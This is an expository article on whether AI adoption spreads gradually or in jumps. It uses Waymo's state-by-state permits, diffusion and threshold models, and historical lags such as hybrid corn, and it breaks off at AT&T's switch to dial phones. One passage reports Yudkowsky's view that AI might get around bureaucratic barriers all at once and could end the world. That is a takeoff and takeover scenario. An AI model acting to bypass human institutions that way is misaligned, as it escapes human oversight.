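# Gradual or sudden: how capable AI spreads across jurisdictions and sectors

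## What does it mean for AI to spread gradually or in a jump?

AI diffusion is the spread of working AI systems into use across places, firms and people. It usually trails invention, because people still have to allow, choose and set up a system that can do a job. Researchers disagree about whether AI spreads gradually or in sudden jumps. Which of these happens affects how much warning societies would get before AI changes them a great deal.

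Driverless taxis are a convenient example of how AI spreads, because the rules differ from state to state while the car stays much the same. Waymo, the driverless-car subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, began carrying public riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (*Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026). Waymo (2026) analysed 270 million driverless miles and put its cars' rate of injury-causing crashes 82% below that of human drivers.

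Waymo has no commercial service in Pennsylvania. It has tested in Philadelphia since July 2025, but it may not run a car there without a safety driver, according to PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year, Waymo won't offer* (2026). The same is true in Pittsburgh, where company officials were still waiting for state permission in September, according to WPXI's *Waymo’s autonomous vehicles now making their way around Pittsburgh* (2026). New York is further from allowing a commercial service. Drivers there must keep one hand on the wheel, and WGY's *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget* (2026) reports that companies can get exemptions for testing but not for a commercial service.

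Lack of permission may not be Waymo's only obstacle in Philadelphia. Its crash figures come from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, none of which has winters like Pennsylvania's, and the company has declined to say when it will take the next step in the city. Still, a car that takes paying passengers in one state but needs a human minder in another illustrates the problem reasonably well.

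### Five stages

Talk of AI "spreading" tends to run together five different things:

- Capability is what an AI system can do when someone is free to use it. For a driverless taxi, that means crossing town safely with nobody at the wheel.
- Permission is the legal right to use the system for real in a given place.
- Deployment is the step of putting it into real service there, with cars, depots and staff.
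- Adoption is people or firms taking up a system that is available to them.
- Economic effect is whatever then happens to output, prices, wages or jobs.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly separates four stages: methods and capabilities, products, early adoption, and the later adaptation of people's habits and institutions. A language model is a capability, for instance, and a code editor built on it is a product. Narayanan warns that testing the model does not show whether the product is useful. He does not treat permission as a separate stage, though it is hard to leave out when describing the spread of robotaxis.

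Gradual change at one stage can lead to sudden change at the next, and sudden change can lead to gradual change. Crash rates fall gradually as engineers improve the software, but a permit is either in force or not, and a regulator can withdraw it in a day. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026 after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. Waymo lost its freeway access that day even though its cars were as capable as before.

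The pattern can reverse between permission and deployment. In November 2025 the same department widened Waymo's southern permit area in a single step, so that it ran from the Mexican border to Ventura County. Public rides in San Diego, which is inside that area, began ten months later.

The gap between capability and use is longer in medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, finds that diagnostic systems as accurate as humans in research settings often take another three to five years to reach clinical use, because regulators have to approve them, hospitals have to fit them into their work and doctors have to learn to use them. AI coding assistants, by contrast, reached widespread use among software developers within one to four years of release.

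A sudden change in use can also have gradual effects. Penicillin was one of the most abrupt advances in medicine, yet the research group AI Impacts found no sharp break from the earlier trend in US syphilis deaths.

### What holds a working system back

A barrier is anything that stops a working system from being used. New York's one-hand rule is a legal barrier. Massachusetts has a social one. Its governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless ride services after a union representing 70,000 app drivers objected, according to *Boston Globe* reporting cited in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). Other barriers are costs and doubts about who pays after an accident.

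A threshold is the level of benefit, reliability or acceptance at which a particular user or authority switches from no to yes. Thresholds turn smooth change into steps. Support for robotaxis in the New York legislature may rise or fall one vote at a time, but it has no effect until there is enough to pass a bill. Until then, outsiders see the same result whether the bill is one vote short or fifty. In February 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow commercial service in smaller cities outside New York City because, her spokesperson said, "the support was not there" (Reuters, *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal*, 2026).

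Setup cost is the fixed cost of starting service in one more place or firm, regardless of how much people then use it. Before its September openings, Waymo spent months checking its cars on local streets, training with fire and police crews, and briefing officials. It had to do this work whether a city then took a thousand rides a week or fifty thousand.

Adoption lag is the time between a technology's first working use anywhere and its use in a given place. Waymo opened the first driverless taxi service to the general public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. San Diego's lag was therefore just under six years, while Philadelphia's is already more than six years and still growing.

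Deployment overhang is the stock of uses that would already work and cover their costs but that a barrier still blocks. It determines how much deployment can follow when the barrier goes. Waymo had tens of thousands of sign-ups in each of its three September cities before it took any public riders there. New York, with its enormous taxi trade, looks like a much larger overhang, but Waymo was still losing money in 2024, so demand for rides doesn't show that they would cover their costs.

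A large overhang behind a single legal barrier can produce a jump in adoption when the law changes. If every place also needs months of setup, adoption will change more slowly than the law did.

### A test for a jump

A jump is a rise in one period that would have taken many periods on the earlier trend. Its size is that rise divided by the usual rise per period.

Suppose driverless cars provide 2% of taxi rides in the first year, then 4%, 6% and 26% in the next three years. The share grows by 2 percentage points a year until the last year, when it grows by 20 points, as much as in ten years at the earlier rate.

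The method follows AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which looked for breaks in 38 historical trends, from bridge spans to explosives. In its example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by 2 units a year, and now stands at 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so AI Impacts counts the new level as arriving 95 years early. By that stricter count, the taxi figure arrives nine years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years of progress a moderate discontinuity and one of 100 years or more a large one. It calls a discontinuity robust only if the old trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it.

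Whether a change counts as a jump depends on the shape one assumes for the old trend. The figures 2%, 4% and 6% fit a straight line, but they also fit, less closely, a quantity that multiplies by about 1.7 a year. On that second reading, the step from 6% to 26% is a multiplication by 4.3, which is only about 2.7 years of earlier growth and hardly a jump. AI Impacts found the same problem in data on the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships, which shows many jumps of more than ten years against a linear or exponential trend, but none against a steeper, hyperbolic one. New technologies often grow exponentially while they are small, so a straight-line test applied early will tend to find too many jumps.

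The choice of measure can matter as much. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar, on admittedly weak evidence. Each of the five stages is a different measure, so a jump in one need not mean a jump in the others.

The test also fails where nothing happened before, because the usual rise is zero and dividing by zero is undefined. This is the case for every first opening in a new city, so the test is useful only at a scale where some earlier trend exists.

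### One city and twenty cities

San Diego went from nothing to a citywide service in a few weeks. Aere (2026), in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, reported the final approval on 21 August. The first public riders followed at the start of September, and on 14 October Waymo opened the app to everyone. A San Diegan who spent the late summer abroad would have come home to a different way of getting around. (Not all cities move this fast. In Dallas, Waymo (2026) took its first riders in February and opened to everyone on 4 August.)

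Now take twenty cities of equal size, each of which switches from no service to full service in a single quarter. If one opens every quarter, the national share of cities with service rises by 5 points each time and reaches 100% after five years. Every city has had a jump and the country has had a straight line. If ten cities open one by one and the other ten then open together, the country has a jump too:

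| End of quarter | One city opens each quarter | Ten open singly, then ten together |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | 55% | 100% |
| 12 | 60% | 100% |

In the right-hand column, the rise in quarter 11 is 50 points instead of the usual 5. The technology and the individual cities are the same in each column, and only the timing differs. Formal models of diffusion produce the same result with thousands of thresholds instead of twenty.

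Real cities differ in size, so a yes from New York would move the national figure more than a yes from Tampa. The national figure can therefore jump because of a yes from one very large city, as well as from many small ones at once.

Waymo's national record so far looks much more like the left-hand column. Mathews (2024), in *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership*, reported 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026. Weekly rides therefore grew by about 19,000 per month over the first period and about 23,000 per month over the second, or 1.2 times as fast. Yet the openings came in clumps, with four new cities in February 2026 alone. These clumps barely show in the national total because Waymo starts small in a new city, inviting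 riders from a waiting list.

Reuters reported that Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week in mid-February 2026. Compared with the March figure of 500,000, that implies roughly half a year's growth in about a month. This jump is probably an artefact. Companies announce round numbers when they pass them, the February figure may have been some weeks old, and four cities with waiting lists could hardly have supplied 100,000 rides a week. Two rough figures taken a short time apart can easily produce an apparent jump.

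### Two expectations

If the total depends on timing, the disagreement comes down to whether barriers will fall separately or together.

Those who expect AI to spread gradually argue that the barriers to adoption are numerous and largely unrelated. There is no reason to expect a union in Boston, a certification rule in Harrisburg and a hospital's computer system to stop delaying adoption in the same month. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about AI that could match people across most mental work, describes a "slow diffusion" camp, which expects approval, liability, reorganisation and infrastructure to delay adoption however capable the systems are. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also expects a smooth curve, but for a different reason. In the written debate of Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he argues that today's AI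 is slow to deploy, very powerful AI will be quick to deploy, and the AI developed in between will take an intermediate time. On this view, the delay shrinks gradually, and the change is visible in the economy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also a writer on AI risk, expects the barriers to hold almost everywhere, because most of them do not depend on how good the technology is. He argues that flawless machine translation would not open borders to workers, since language is not what keeps them out. Rich countries could grow by building more houses but often forbid it: "Oh, that's illegal? Well, so will be AIs building houses!" He therefore expects better AI to add little deployment until some system can get around the bureaucracy, at which point the barriers stop mattering all at once. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his view that AI could end the world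 before ordinary people can buy self-driving cars. He and Christiano disagree more broadly about takeoff speed, meaning how quickly the world moves from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms it.

One can expect barriers to adoption to fall together without expecting catastrophe. The "rapid diffusion" camp in the same review of forecasts imagines systems that adapt themselves to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. One such advance would lower setup costs in thousands of firms at the same time. The camp also notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Adoption can be that fast when hardly anyone has to give permission first.

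Robotaxis count against the strongest form of Yudkowsky's view, since Arizona, Texas, Florida, Colorado and others have allowed them while New York and Massachusetts have not. They are weak evidence about the rest of his view, because his claim was about the whole economy and half a million taxi rides a week is a very small part of it.

Signs that barriers share a cause would be better evidence, and there are some. California's freeway order applied only in California, but Waymo took its cars off freeways in every market where it ran them, so one decision stopped a service in several states within days. Conversely, a federal law that overrode state rules might open New York, Boston and Philadelphia on the same date, and Reuters mentions lawmakers who want Congress to make driverless cars easier to deploy nationally. Waymo would still need months to prepare in each city, so the sharpness of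 the national rise would depend on how many cities it could prepare at once.

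## When do many separate thresholds add up to a smooth curve?

The opening dates in the twenty-city example were assumptions. Models of diffusion are meant to explain such dates. Most of these models come from work on consumer goods, farming and crowds, and researchers have rarely fitted them to AI. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, found only a few formal attempts, including one on American AI patents and one on the use of AI and other digital technologies by 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The older models are still useful because they show which facts about adopters determine whether the total rises smoothly or jumps.

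### Users who copy users

In the contagion model, people take up a technology when they come across it, either through someone who already uses it or through an outside source such as advertising. The standard version comes from the marketing scholar Frank Bass, who published it in 1969:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

- F is the share of potential users who have adopted, from 0 to 1.
- t is time, and dF/dt is the speed at which the share is growing.
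- p is the strength of outside influence: the rate at which people who have not adopted do so because of advertising or news.
- q is the strength of imitation. The equation multiplies it by F because more users means more people to copy.
- 1 − F is the share of people who have yet to adopt.

Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to copy, speeds up as their number rises, and slows again when few people are left to adopt, so the curve is S-shaped. If nobody has adopted at the start, the solution is F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t)). With p = 0.0025 and q = 0.75 a year, 0.4% of people have adopted after one year, 12% after five and 86% after ten.

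Contagion describes the spread of a free app reasonably well, because the main things holding people back are not having heard of it and not knowing anyone who uses it. It describes the spread of robotaxi permits less well, because legislators in Albany, for example, have certainly heard of robotaxis already.

### Adopters with thresholds of their own

The threshold model drops the copying. Each adopter acts as soon as the benefit exceeds its own cost, and adopters act at different times because their costs differ. If the costs follow a bell curve, the share that has switched by time t is:

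F(t) = Φ((b(t) − μ)/σ)

Here b(t) is the benefit at time t, μ is the average threshold and σ is the spread of thresholds (their standard deviation). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of the area under a bell curve to the left of a given point.

Suppose the benefit of an AI system starts at zero and rises by one unit a year, and each jurisdiction adopts the system when the benefit reaches its threshold. If the thresholds average 10, the average jurisdiction adopts in year 10. If their standard deviation is 4, about two-thirds of them lie between 6 and 14, and only about 10% of jurisdictions adopt even in the busiest year. In a country of fifty states, that is five, give or take two by chance, so the national total rises gradually over two decades.

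With a spread of 0.5, about 68% of jurisdictions switch in the year centred on year 10, compared with about 16% the year before and 0.1% the year before that. Adoption jumps even though the benefit rises at the same steady pace.

A fast rise in the benefit can also cause a jump. If the spread stays at 4 but the benefit rises from 6 to 14 within a year, 68% of jurisdictions switch in that year too. The share that switches in the busiest year depends on the yearly gain in benefit, g, divided by the spread, σ, and equals 2Φ(g/2σ) − 1. People who expect AI to improve very quickly therefore have some reason to expect steeper adoption, even if they think jurisdictions differ as much as ever.

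The threshold model has a serious weakness as a forecasting tool. Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, points out that we can infer very little about the shape of the curve without knowing both the distribution of thresholds and the path of whatever drives adoption. If we can choose both freely, we can reproduce any rising curve after the fact.

### Two mechanisms, one curve

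The contagion and threshold models tell quite different stories, yet both produce S-curves. Geroski (2000), in *Models of technology diffusion*, treats the S-curve as the main fact that any theory of diffusion has to explain, and contagion and differing thresholds as the leading rival explanations of it. The worked example shows how close the two can come. A Bass curve with p = 0.007 and q = 0.4 almost coincides with the threshold curve that has a spread of 4:

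| Year | Threshold model | Contagion model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 7% |
| 8 | 31% | 30% |
| 12 | 69% | 69% |
| 16 | 93% | 92% |
| 20 | 99% | 98% |

No real data set on AI adoption is accurate enough to tell these columns apart. But the two mechanisms call for different policies, since a publicity campaign would speed up contagion but would not affect a jurisdiction that is waiting for a lower accident rate. They also respond differently when a barrier falls, so a smooth S-curve in the past is poor evidence that the next stretch will be smooth.

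Some finer details of the curve do separate the mechanisms. Young proves that pure contagion cannot speed up once half the population has adopted, however much people differ in how readily they adopt. If adoption is still accelerating at 60%, pure contagion cannot explain it. The test can rule out pure contagion but not confirm it, because a curve that slows after the halfway point is consistent with nearly every mechanism.

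Another clue is how heavily each adopter uses the technology. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, reasons that if adopters differ in how much they want a product, the keenest buy first, so average use falls as others join. If adoption spreads by contagion, the early users are a random sample and average use stays flat. Both predictions change if the product becomes more useful as more people have it. He tested this on American fax machines, whose numbers rose sharply around 1987. Pages per machine first rose and then fell, as he would expect if adopters differed and a fax became more useful as more people had one. But offices had also been sharing machines less as prices fell, which would itself reduce pages per machine, so the data fit contagion as well.

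Learning from others and differing thresholds probably both operate much of the time. Kandler and Steele compared the two as explanations for the spread of modern technologies, found that typical adoption data fit either one, and proposed a model combining them.

### When thresholds share a cause

The gentle curve in the worked example depends on jurisdictions having different thresholds for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that each threshold is the sum of a local part and a shared part, such as the national mood about AI. The shared part moves every jurisdiction's date in the same direction, so only the local part spreads the dates out.

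If the overall spread is 4 and the correlation between jurisdictions is 0.5, the local spread is 2.8 and the busiest year brings in 14% of jurisdictions instead of 10%. At a correlation of 0.9, the local spread is 1.3 and the busiest year brings in 31%. Correlation has to be very high before it makes much difference. Some common influence on regulators in different states is easy to find, but its existence alone is little reason to expect a jump.

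When thresholds are correlated, a forecaster who doesn't know the shared part has to average over many possible dates, and the average is the gentle curve with its 10% a year. The actual curve will be steeper, and the forecaster can't predict when the steep rise will come.

A shared ban is an extreme kind of shared cause. Suppose national law forbids the system until year 14, and the spread of thresholds is 4. By year 14 the benefit has reached 14 units, which exceeds the thresholds of 84% of jurisdictions. Those jurisdictions all become eligible on the day the ban ends. Without the ban, they would have approved the system one after another over more than a decade.

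The 84% is the deployment overhang. A shared barrier produces a jump only if it outlasts many of the separate ones, so the size of the overhang depends on when the ban ends. Repeal in year 2 would free only 2% of jurisdictions at once, and the national curve from then on would look as if there had never been a ban. Repeal in year 10 would free 50%, and repeal in year 18 would free 98%.

### From permission to use

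Eligible jurisdictions still have to set the system up. If setup takes three years on average and the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, a jurisdiction that is not yet operating has about a 3% chance of starting in any given month, however long it has already waited. The share of the eligible group operating after t years is then 1 − e^(−t/3).

One year after the ban ends, the jurisdictions in that group that are operating make up only about 24% of all jurisdictions. The figure reaches 53% after three years and 68% after five. Use therefore grows over several years, even though permission came all at once. The growth is still faster than it would have been without a ban. In that case, the same setup times would have added at most 8% of jurisdictions a year, though about 60% would already have been operating by year 14.

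Variation in setup times, not the average delay, smooths the jump into a ramp. If every jurisdiction needed exactly three years, none would open for three years and then 84% would open on the same day. This matters for AI because suppliers tend to standardise their setup procedure as they gain experience, which would make openings faster and closer together.

The exponential assumption overstates early growth because it has some places opening almost immediately. Local preparations for robotaxis take months, so a real curve would probably start with a flat stretch. Growth could start sooner if a company prepared before it had permission, as Waymo is doing in Philadelphia.

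### Adopters who watch one another

Regulators in the worked example consider only their own costs and benefits. In practice, an official may find it easier to approve something that other states have already approved. How much real regulators copy each other is an empirical question, but the theory shows that the answer could matter a lot.

The classic treatment is sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One will riot even if nobody else does, one will join if there is one rioter, one if there are two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, then the third, until all 100 are rioting.

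If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, yet only the original one riots. A newspaper would describe the rioting crowd as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens. Granovetter concludes that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes."

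The same arithmetic applies to fifty state regulators. Suppose the first will license driverless cars on its own, the second will follow one other state, the third will follow two, and so on. If an election then makes the second state wait for two others instead of one, licensing stops at one state. A single further approval would bring in all the rest, but observers would see forty-nine refusals and conclude that the country was hostile to driverless cars.

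Granovetter's crowd with exactly one person at each threshold is artificial, so he also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation was below about 12.2, the riot ended with six people or fewer. Just above that value, nearly all 100 joined.

A narrow spread produced the jump in the worked example but prevents one in Granovetter's crowd, because nothing pushes that crowd from outside. If everybody's threshold is close to 25, nobody acts first and the crowd never moves. In the worked example, the benefit keeps rising until someone acts, and a narrow spread means that the rest soon follow.

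Cabral combined the two forces in a model where the cost of adopting falls over time and the benefit grows with the number of users. He proved that adoption jumps if and only if the spread of adopters is below a critical value, which depends on how much of the benefit comes from other users. In his illustration, which has an average of 5 and a spread of 1, adoption is continuous if a quarter of the benefit comes from others and jumps if half of it does. He adds that people take time to notice what others have done, so the recorded path would be a steep S-curve rather than a vertical line.

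The worked example can be extended in the same way to regulators who copy each other. In this version, each approval elsewhere adds to the benefit a regulator sees. If unanimous approval elsewhere adds as much as five years of technical progress, and the spread is 4, about 20% of jurisdictions switch in the busiest year instead of 10%, and half have switched by year 7.5 instead of year 10. The curve is still smooth. If unanimous approval adds as much as twelve years of progress, the share that has switched climbs gradually to 27% and then jumps to 90% soon after year 4.

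Adoption changes from gradual to sudden when the effect of copying is about 2.5 times the spread in thresholds, which is ten years of progress here. With a spread of 0.5, little more than one year of progress would be enough. Copying alone is therefore not enough to predict a jump, since regulators who differ widely would have to give each other's decisions a great deal of weight.

### How fragile is a cascade?

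Chance plays a large part in Granovetter's model. He supposed that crowds of 100 form at random from a city where each threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. In 37% of such crowds nobody is willing to start, and in another 14% one person starts but nobody is ready to follow. So about half of these crowds produce one rioter or none, although everyone would riot if the whole city were the crowd. When he had people give more weight to what their friends were doing, the perfect cascade of 100 usually shrank to one rioter. Regulators who look mainly at neighbouring states could get stuck in the same way.

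Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, think this picture makes cascades look too fragile because it assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. They let people occasionally act against their thresholds, with an average error rate of 3%, and let those who had joined drop out again. They drew the thresholds from Granovetter's bell curve at its critical spread. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds of 100 reached nearly full participation and the others stalled. With the errors, every crowd reached full participation within about 25 rounds, because someone eventually acted before their threshold was met and kept the cascade going.

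The result depends heavily on the size of the group. Crowds of 1,000 took about ten rounds. In groups of ten, the outcomes varied nearly as much with errors as without them, even after 100 rounds. Regulators are a small group too. Perhaps ten of the fifty American states account for most of the taxi trade, so a single governor might start a cascade or hold it up for years. Confident predictions of when such a small group will tip are probably unjustified.

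### An experiment on committed minorities

Neither paper tested its model on real people. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) did test a closely related idea, that a small group that refuses to change its behavior can overturn what everyone else does.

The researchers recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software randomly paired people within their group and showed both partners the same photograph of a face. Each partner typed a name for the face, and both earned money if the names matched or lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on a single name.

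The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name. They ran five trials, each with one group in which confederates made up less than 25% and another in which they made up 25% or more. In the groups with smaller minorities, an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the final round. In all five groups with larger minorities, between 72% and 100% were using it. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one trial, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

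This is good evidence that tipping points exist in real groups, and that people can seem unwilling to change when their group is just short of one. It is much weaker evidence for any particular threshold. The study had only ten groups, and Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value. In their model, the tipping point depends on how many past encounters people remember, and it rises somewhat if people are attached to the old convention.

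The participants in the experiment had no reason to prefer one name to another except that other people were using it, and they were penalised every time they failed to match. A state that bans robotaxis while its neighbour allows them faces no such penalty, so the result does not show that thirteen states, a quarter of fifty, could tip the rest into licensing driverless cars. Driverless lorries are perhaps a closer fit, because a lorry is worth much less if it is not allowed to cross the state line. Regulators also answer to unions, courts and voters, who have preferences about the outcome.

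Regulators may also care more about how earlier approvals turned out than about how many there were. In what Young calls social learning, adopters wait until earlier adopters' results provide enough evidence. The evidence accumulates with years of use, so in the simplest version five states with two years' experience count for as much as one state with ten. Young shows that adoption of this kind always slows at first, after the initial optimists have acted, because few places are producing evidence. It may later accelerate very sharply. (The early slowdown can disappear if results arrive in batches, as they did each season with hybrid corn.) A long quiet period after the first few approvals is therefore equally compatible with a later rush and with no further approvals.

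### The four quantities that decide the pattern

Whether AI use rises smoothly or jumps depends on how spread out the thresholds are, how correlated they are, how long setup takes and the supply capacity, which is the number of places suppliers can open in a year. For the worked example, the table shows the share of all jurisdictions added in the busiest year as these factors vary. It leaves out copying and keeps the average setup time at three years.

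| Case | Gain permission | Start operating |
|---|---|---|
| Spread 4, independent thresholds | 10% | 8% |
| Spread 4, correlation 0.9 | 31% | 17% |
| Spread 0.5, independent thresholds | 68% | 23% |
| Spread 4, common ban until year 14 | 84% in one day | 25% |
| Same ban, suppliers can open 5% a year | 84% in one day | 5% |

(The 25% consists of the 24% from the group that the repeal freed, plus a few jurisdictions whose own thresholds fall in the following year.)

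Spread and correlation determine the figures in the permission column, and copying works much like extra correlation because it pulls the dates together. Setup time and supply capacity determine how much of a jump in permission carries over into use. With a three-year setup time, the busiest year has about as many openings whether 68% of jurisdictions gain permission in a year or 84% gain it in a day.

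Robotaxis would spread faster if setup took less time. With an average setup time of ten months, as in San Diego, they would be operating in 59% of all jurisdictions within a year of the repeal, and with an average of six months, in 73%. Software that needs no depots or local staff could be set up faster still, so robotaxis might spread gradually after the same legal change, while an AI legal adviser might spread almost at once.

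Those figures assume that suppliers can serve everyone who is ready. If they can open only 5% of jurisdictions a year, adoption rises in a straight line after the repeal, taking about 17 years to serve the initial 84%, and the jump appears only in the length of the queue. Firms may also choose to be slow. *Diffusion with Variable Production Lead Times* (Tse, 2007) models companies entering a new industry that can either set up production quickly or take longer for a better chance that their technology will work. This choice alone can make diffusion gradual, and more so in industries where there is more to learn.

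Capacity rarely stays constant, though, because a long queue attracts investment. If suppliers opened 5% of jurisdictions in the first year and doubled that rate annually, they would have opened 35% after three years and 75% after four. They might also invest too much, which leads to cycles of boom and bust in Roman and Bertolotti's model.

Growing capacity makes use accelerate after a barrier falls, but Young shows that delay alone never can, whatever the mix of fast and slow adopters. If openings speed up each year after a repeal, varied setup times can't be the whole explanation, and growing supply and copying are the obvious other causes to check.

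## How long did earlier technologies take to spread?

The historical record shows how long delays in diffusion have lasted and what caused them, whereas a model can only show why they might occur. Economists have measured the spread of dozens of technologies, from cotton spindles to the internet. Delays ranged from a few years to more than a century, and often continued long after the technology worked.

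### Corn bred for one district at a time

Hybrid corn is seed from a controlled cross between inbred lines. It yielded 15 to 20% more than the varieties American farmers had been growing, and it didn't require them to change much about how they farmed. Iowa's farmers planted it on 6% of their corn land in 1935 and 90% in 1940, while Georgia's farmers had barely started planting it by 1948.

The economist Zvi Griliches set out to explain the difference. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-curve to the yearly figures for 31 states and for 132 smaller districts within them:

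P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

- P is the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in year t.
- K is the ceiling, the share at which the curve levels off.
- b is the speed. If b is 1, farmers take about four years to go from 12% to 88% of the ceiling, and if b is 0.5 they take eight.
- a fixes the position of the curve in time. Griliches dated each area's start to the year when P reached a tenth of K.

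His estimates for five of the states show the pattern:

| State | Start | Years from 12% to 88% of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 3.9 | 100% |
| Ohio | 1937 | 5.8 | 100% |
| Kentucky | 1940 | 6.8 | 90% |
| Texas | 1944 | 7.3 | 78% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 8.0 | 80% |

Iowa's fitted curve rises by 25 percentage points in its busiest year. An average of the curves for all 31 states, with each state counting equally, never rises by more than about 6 points a year. Part of the difference comes from slower adoption in the South, but much of it comes from the twelve years between the first starts and the last. (Weighting the states by their corn acreage would make the average steeper, because the biggest growers started close together.)

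The areas that started late were mostly waiting for suitable seed. Griliches called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing", since breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality. A hybrid has to suit the length of the growing season, which depends largely on latitude, so hybrid corn spread faster from east to west than from north to south. Once a hybrid clearly outyielded the old varieties in an area, farmers there took only about two more years to reach the 10% mark.

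Seed companies also chose which areas to enter first, and Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, found that they started where corn was most densely planted. The rank correlation between density and date of entry was about 0.7, or 0.9 without the Southeast, where public research stations were slow to produce good hybrids and private seed companies faced obstacles.

Profit seems to explain much of the difference in speed as well. Hybrid seed raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, so it added more bushels on good land. Farmers doubted the seed at first, and almost all of them tried it on part of their land, where a large gain was easier to notice than a small one. Griliches conceded that areas of the United States with poor corn usually had poor farmers too, which makes it hard to separate the effect of profit from that of wealth or education. His best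 counterexample was the western edge of the Corn Belt, where corn yields were low but farmers were not especially poor, and hybrids still spread slowly.

### Two centuries of technology in 166 countries

The corn example covers only one crop in one country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

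Few countries recorded when someone first used a telephone or a lorry, so the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn inferred each adoption lag, the delay between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, from later data such as the number of cars in use or the tonnage of steamships. In their model, use of a new technology grows quickly at first and then settles towards a steady trend. If two countries have similar incomes, the one whose curve is still bending sharply probably started later than the one whose curve has straightened out. The bend comes from a term proportional to ln(t − τ − D), where t is the current year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. Comin and Hobijn chose the D that best fitted each country's curve.

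In a working version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) put the average lag at 47 years and the median at 35, so some very long lags pull the average up. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags and differences between countries for only 18%, so the technology is a better predictor of the lag than the country.

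Technologies invented ten years later had lags about 4.3 years shorter on average. The data end in 2003, so they cannot contain a lag of more than about 20 years for the internet, and this exaggerates the speed of the newest technologies. But Comin and Hobijn found almost the same rate of decline before 1950, where this problem is much smaller. The method also gave plausible and precise estimates for only about two-thirds of the country and technology pairs, and it covers only technologies that eventually succeeded.

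A country can adopt a technology after a short lag and still use it little. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and separated the lag from the amount of use. A late start shifts a country's curve to the right, and light use shifts it down. They removed the effect of national income, so the downward shift shows how much less a country uses a technology than its income would predict, relative to the Western average.

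| Technology | Invented | Average lag in years | Typical intensity of use (West = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

Lags shrank by about 1.1% outside the West, and by about 0.8% in the West, for each year later that a technology was invented. Over the same two centuries, the gap in intensity widened by about 0.5% a year. The table shows that this widening was uneven. Most of it may have come in a single break around 1860, though Comin and Mestieri found that a steady trend fitted slightly better.

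In a growth model that includes the trends in both when technologies arrived and how intensively they were used, the income gap between Western and other countries grew by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, compared with an actual factor of 3.9. Late arrival explained much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and light use explained the divergence in the twentieth. A map showing that a technology has reached every country is therefore a poor guide to its effect on output.

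### Replacing the telephone operator

AT&T was slow to switch to dial telephones even though it controlled nearly every decision. It dominated the American telephone network, made its own equipment and had easy access to capital. It also had a strong reason to automate. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half of its workers were operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into switchboards.

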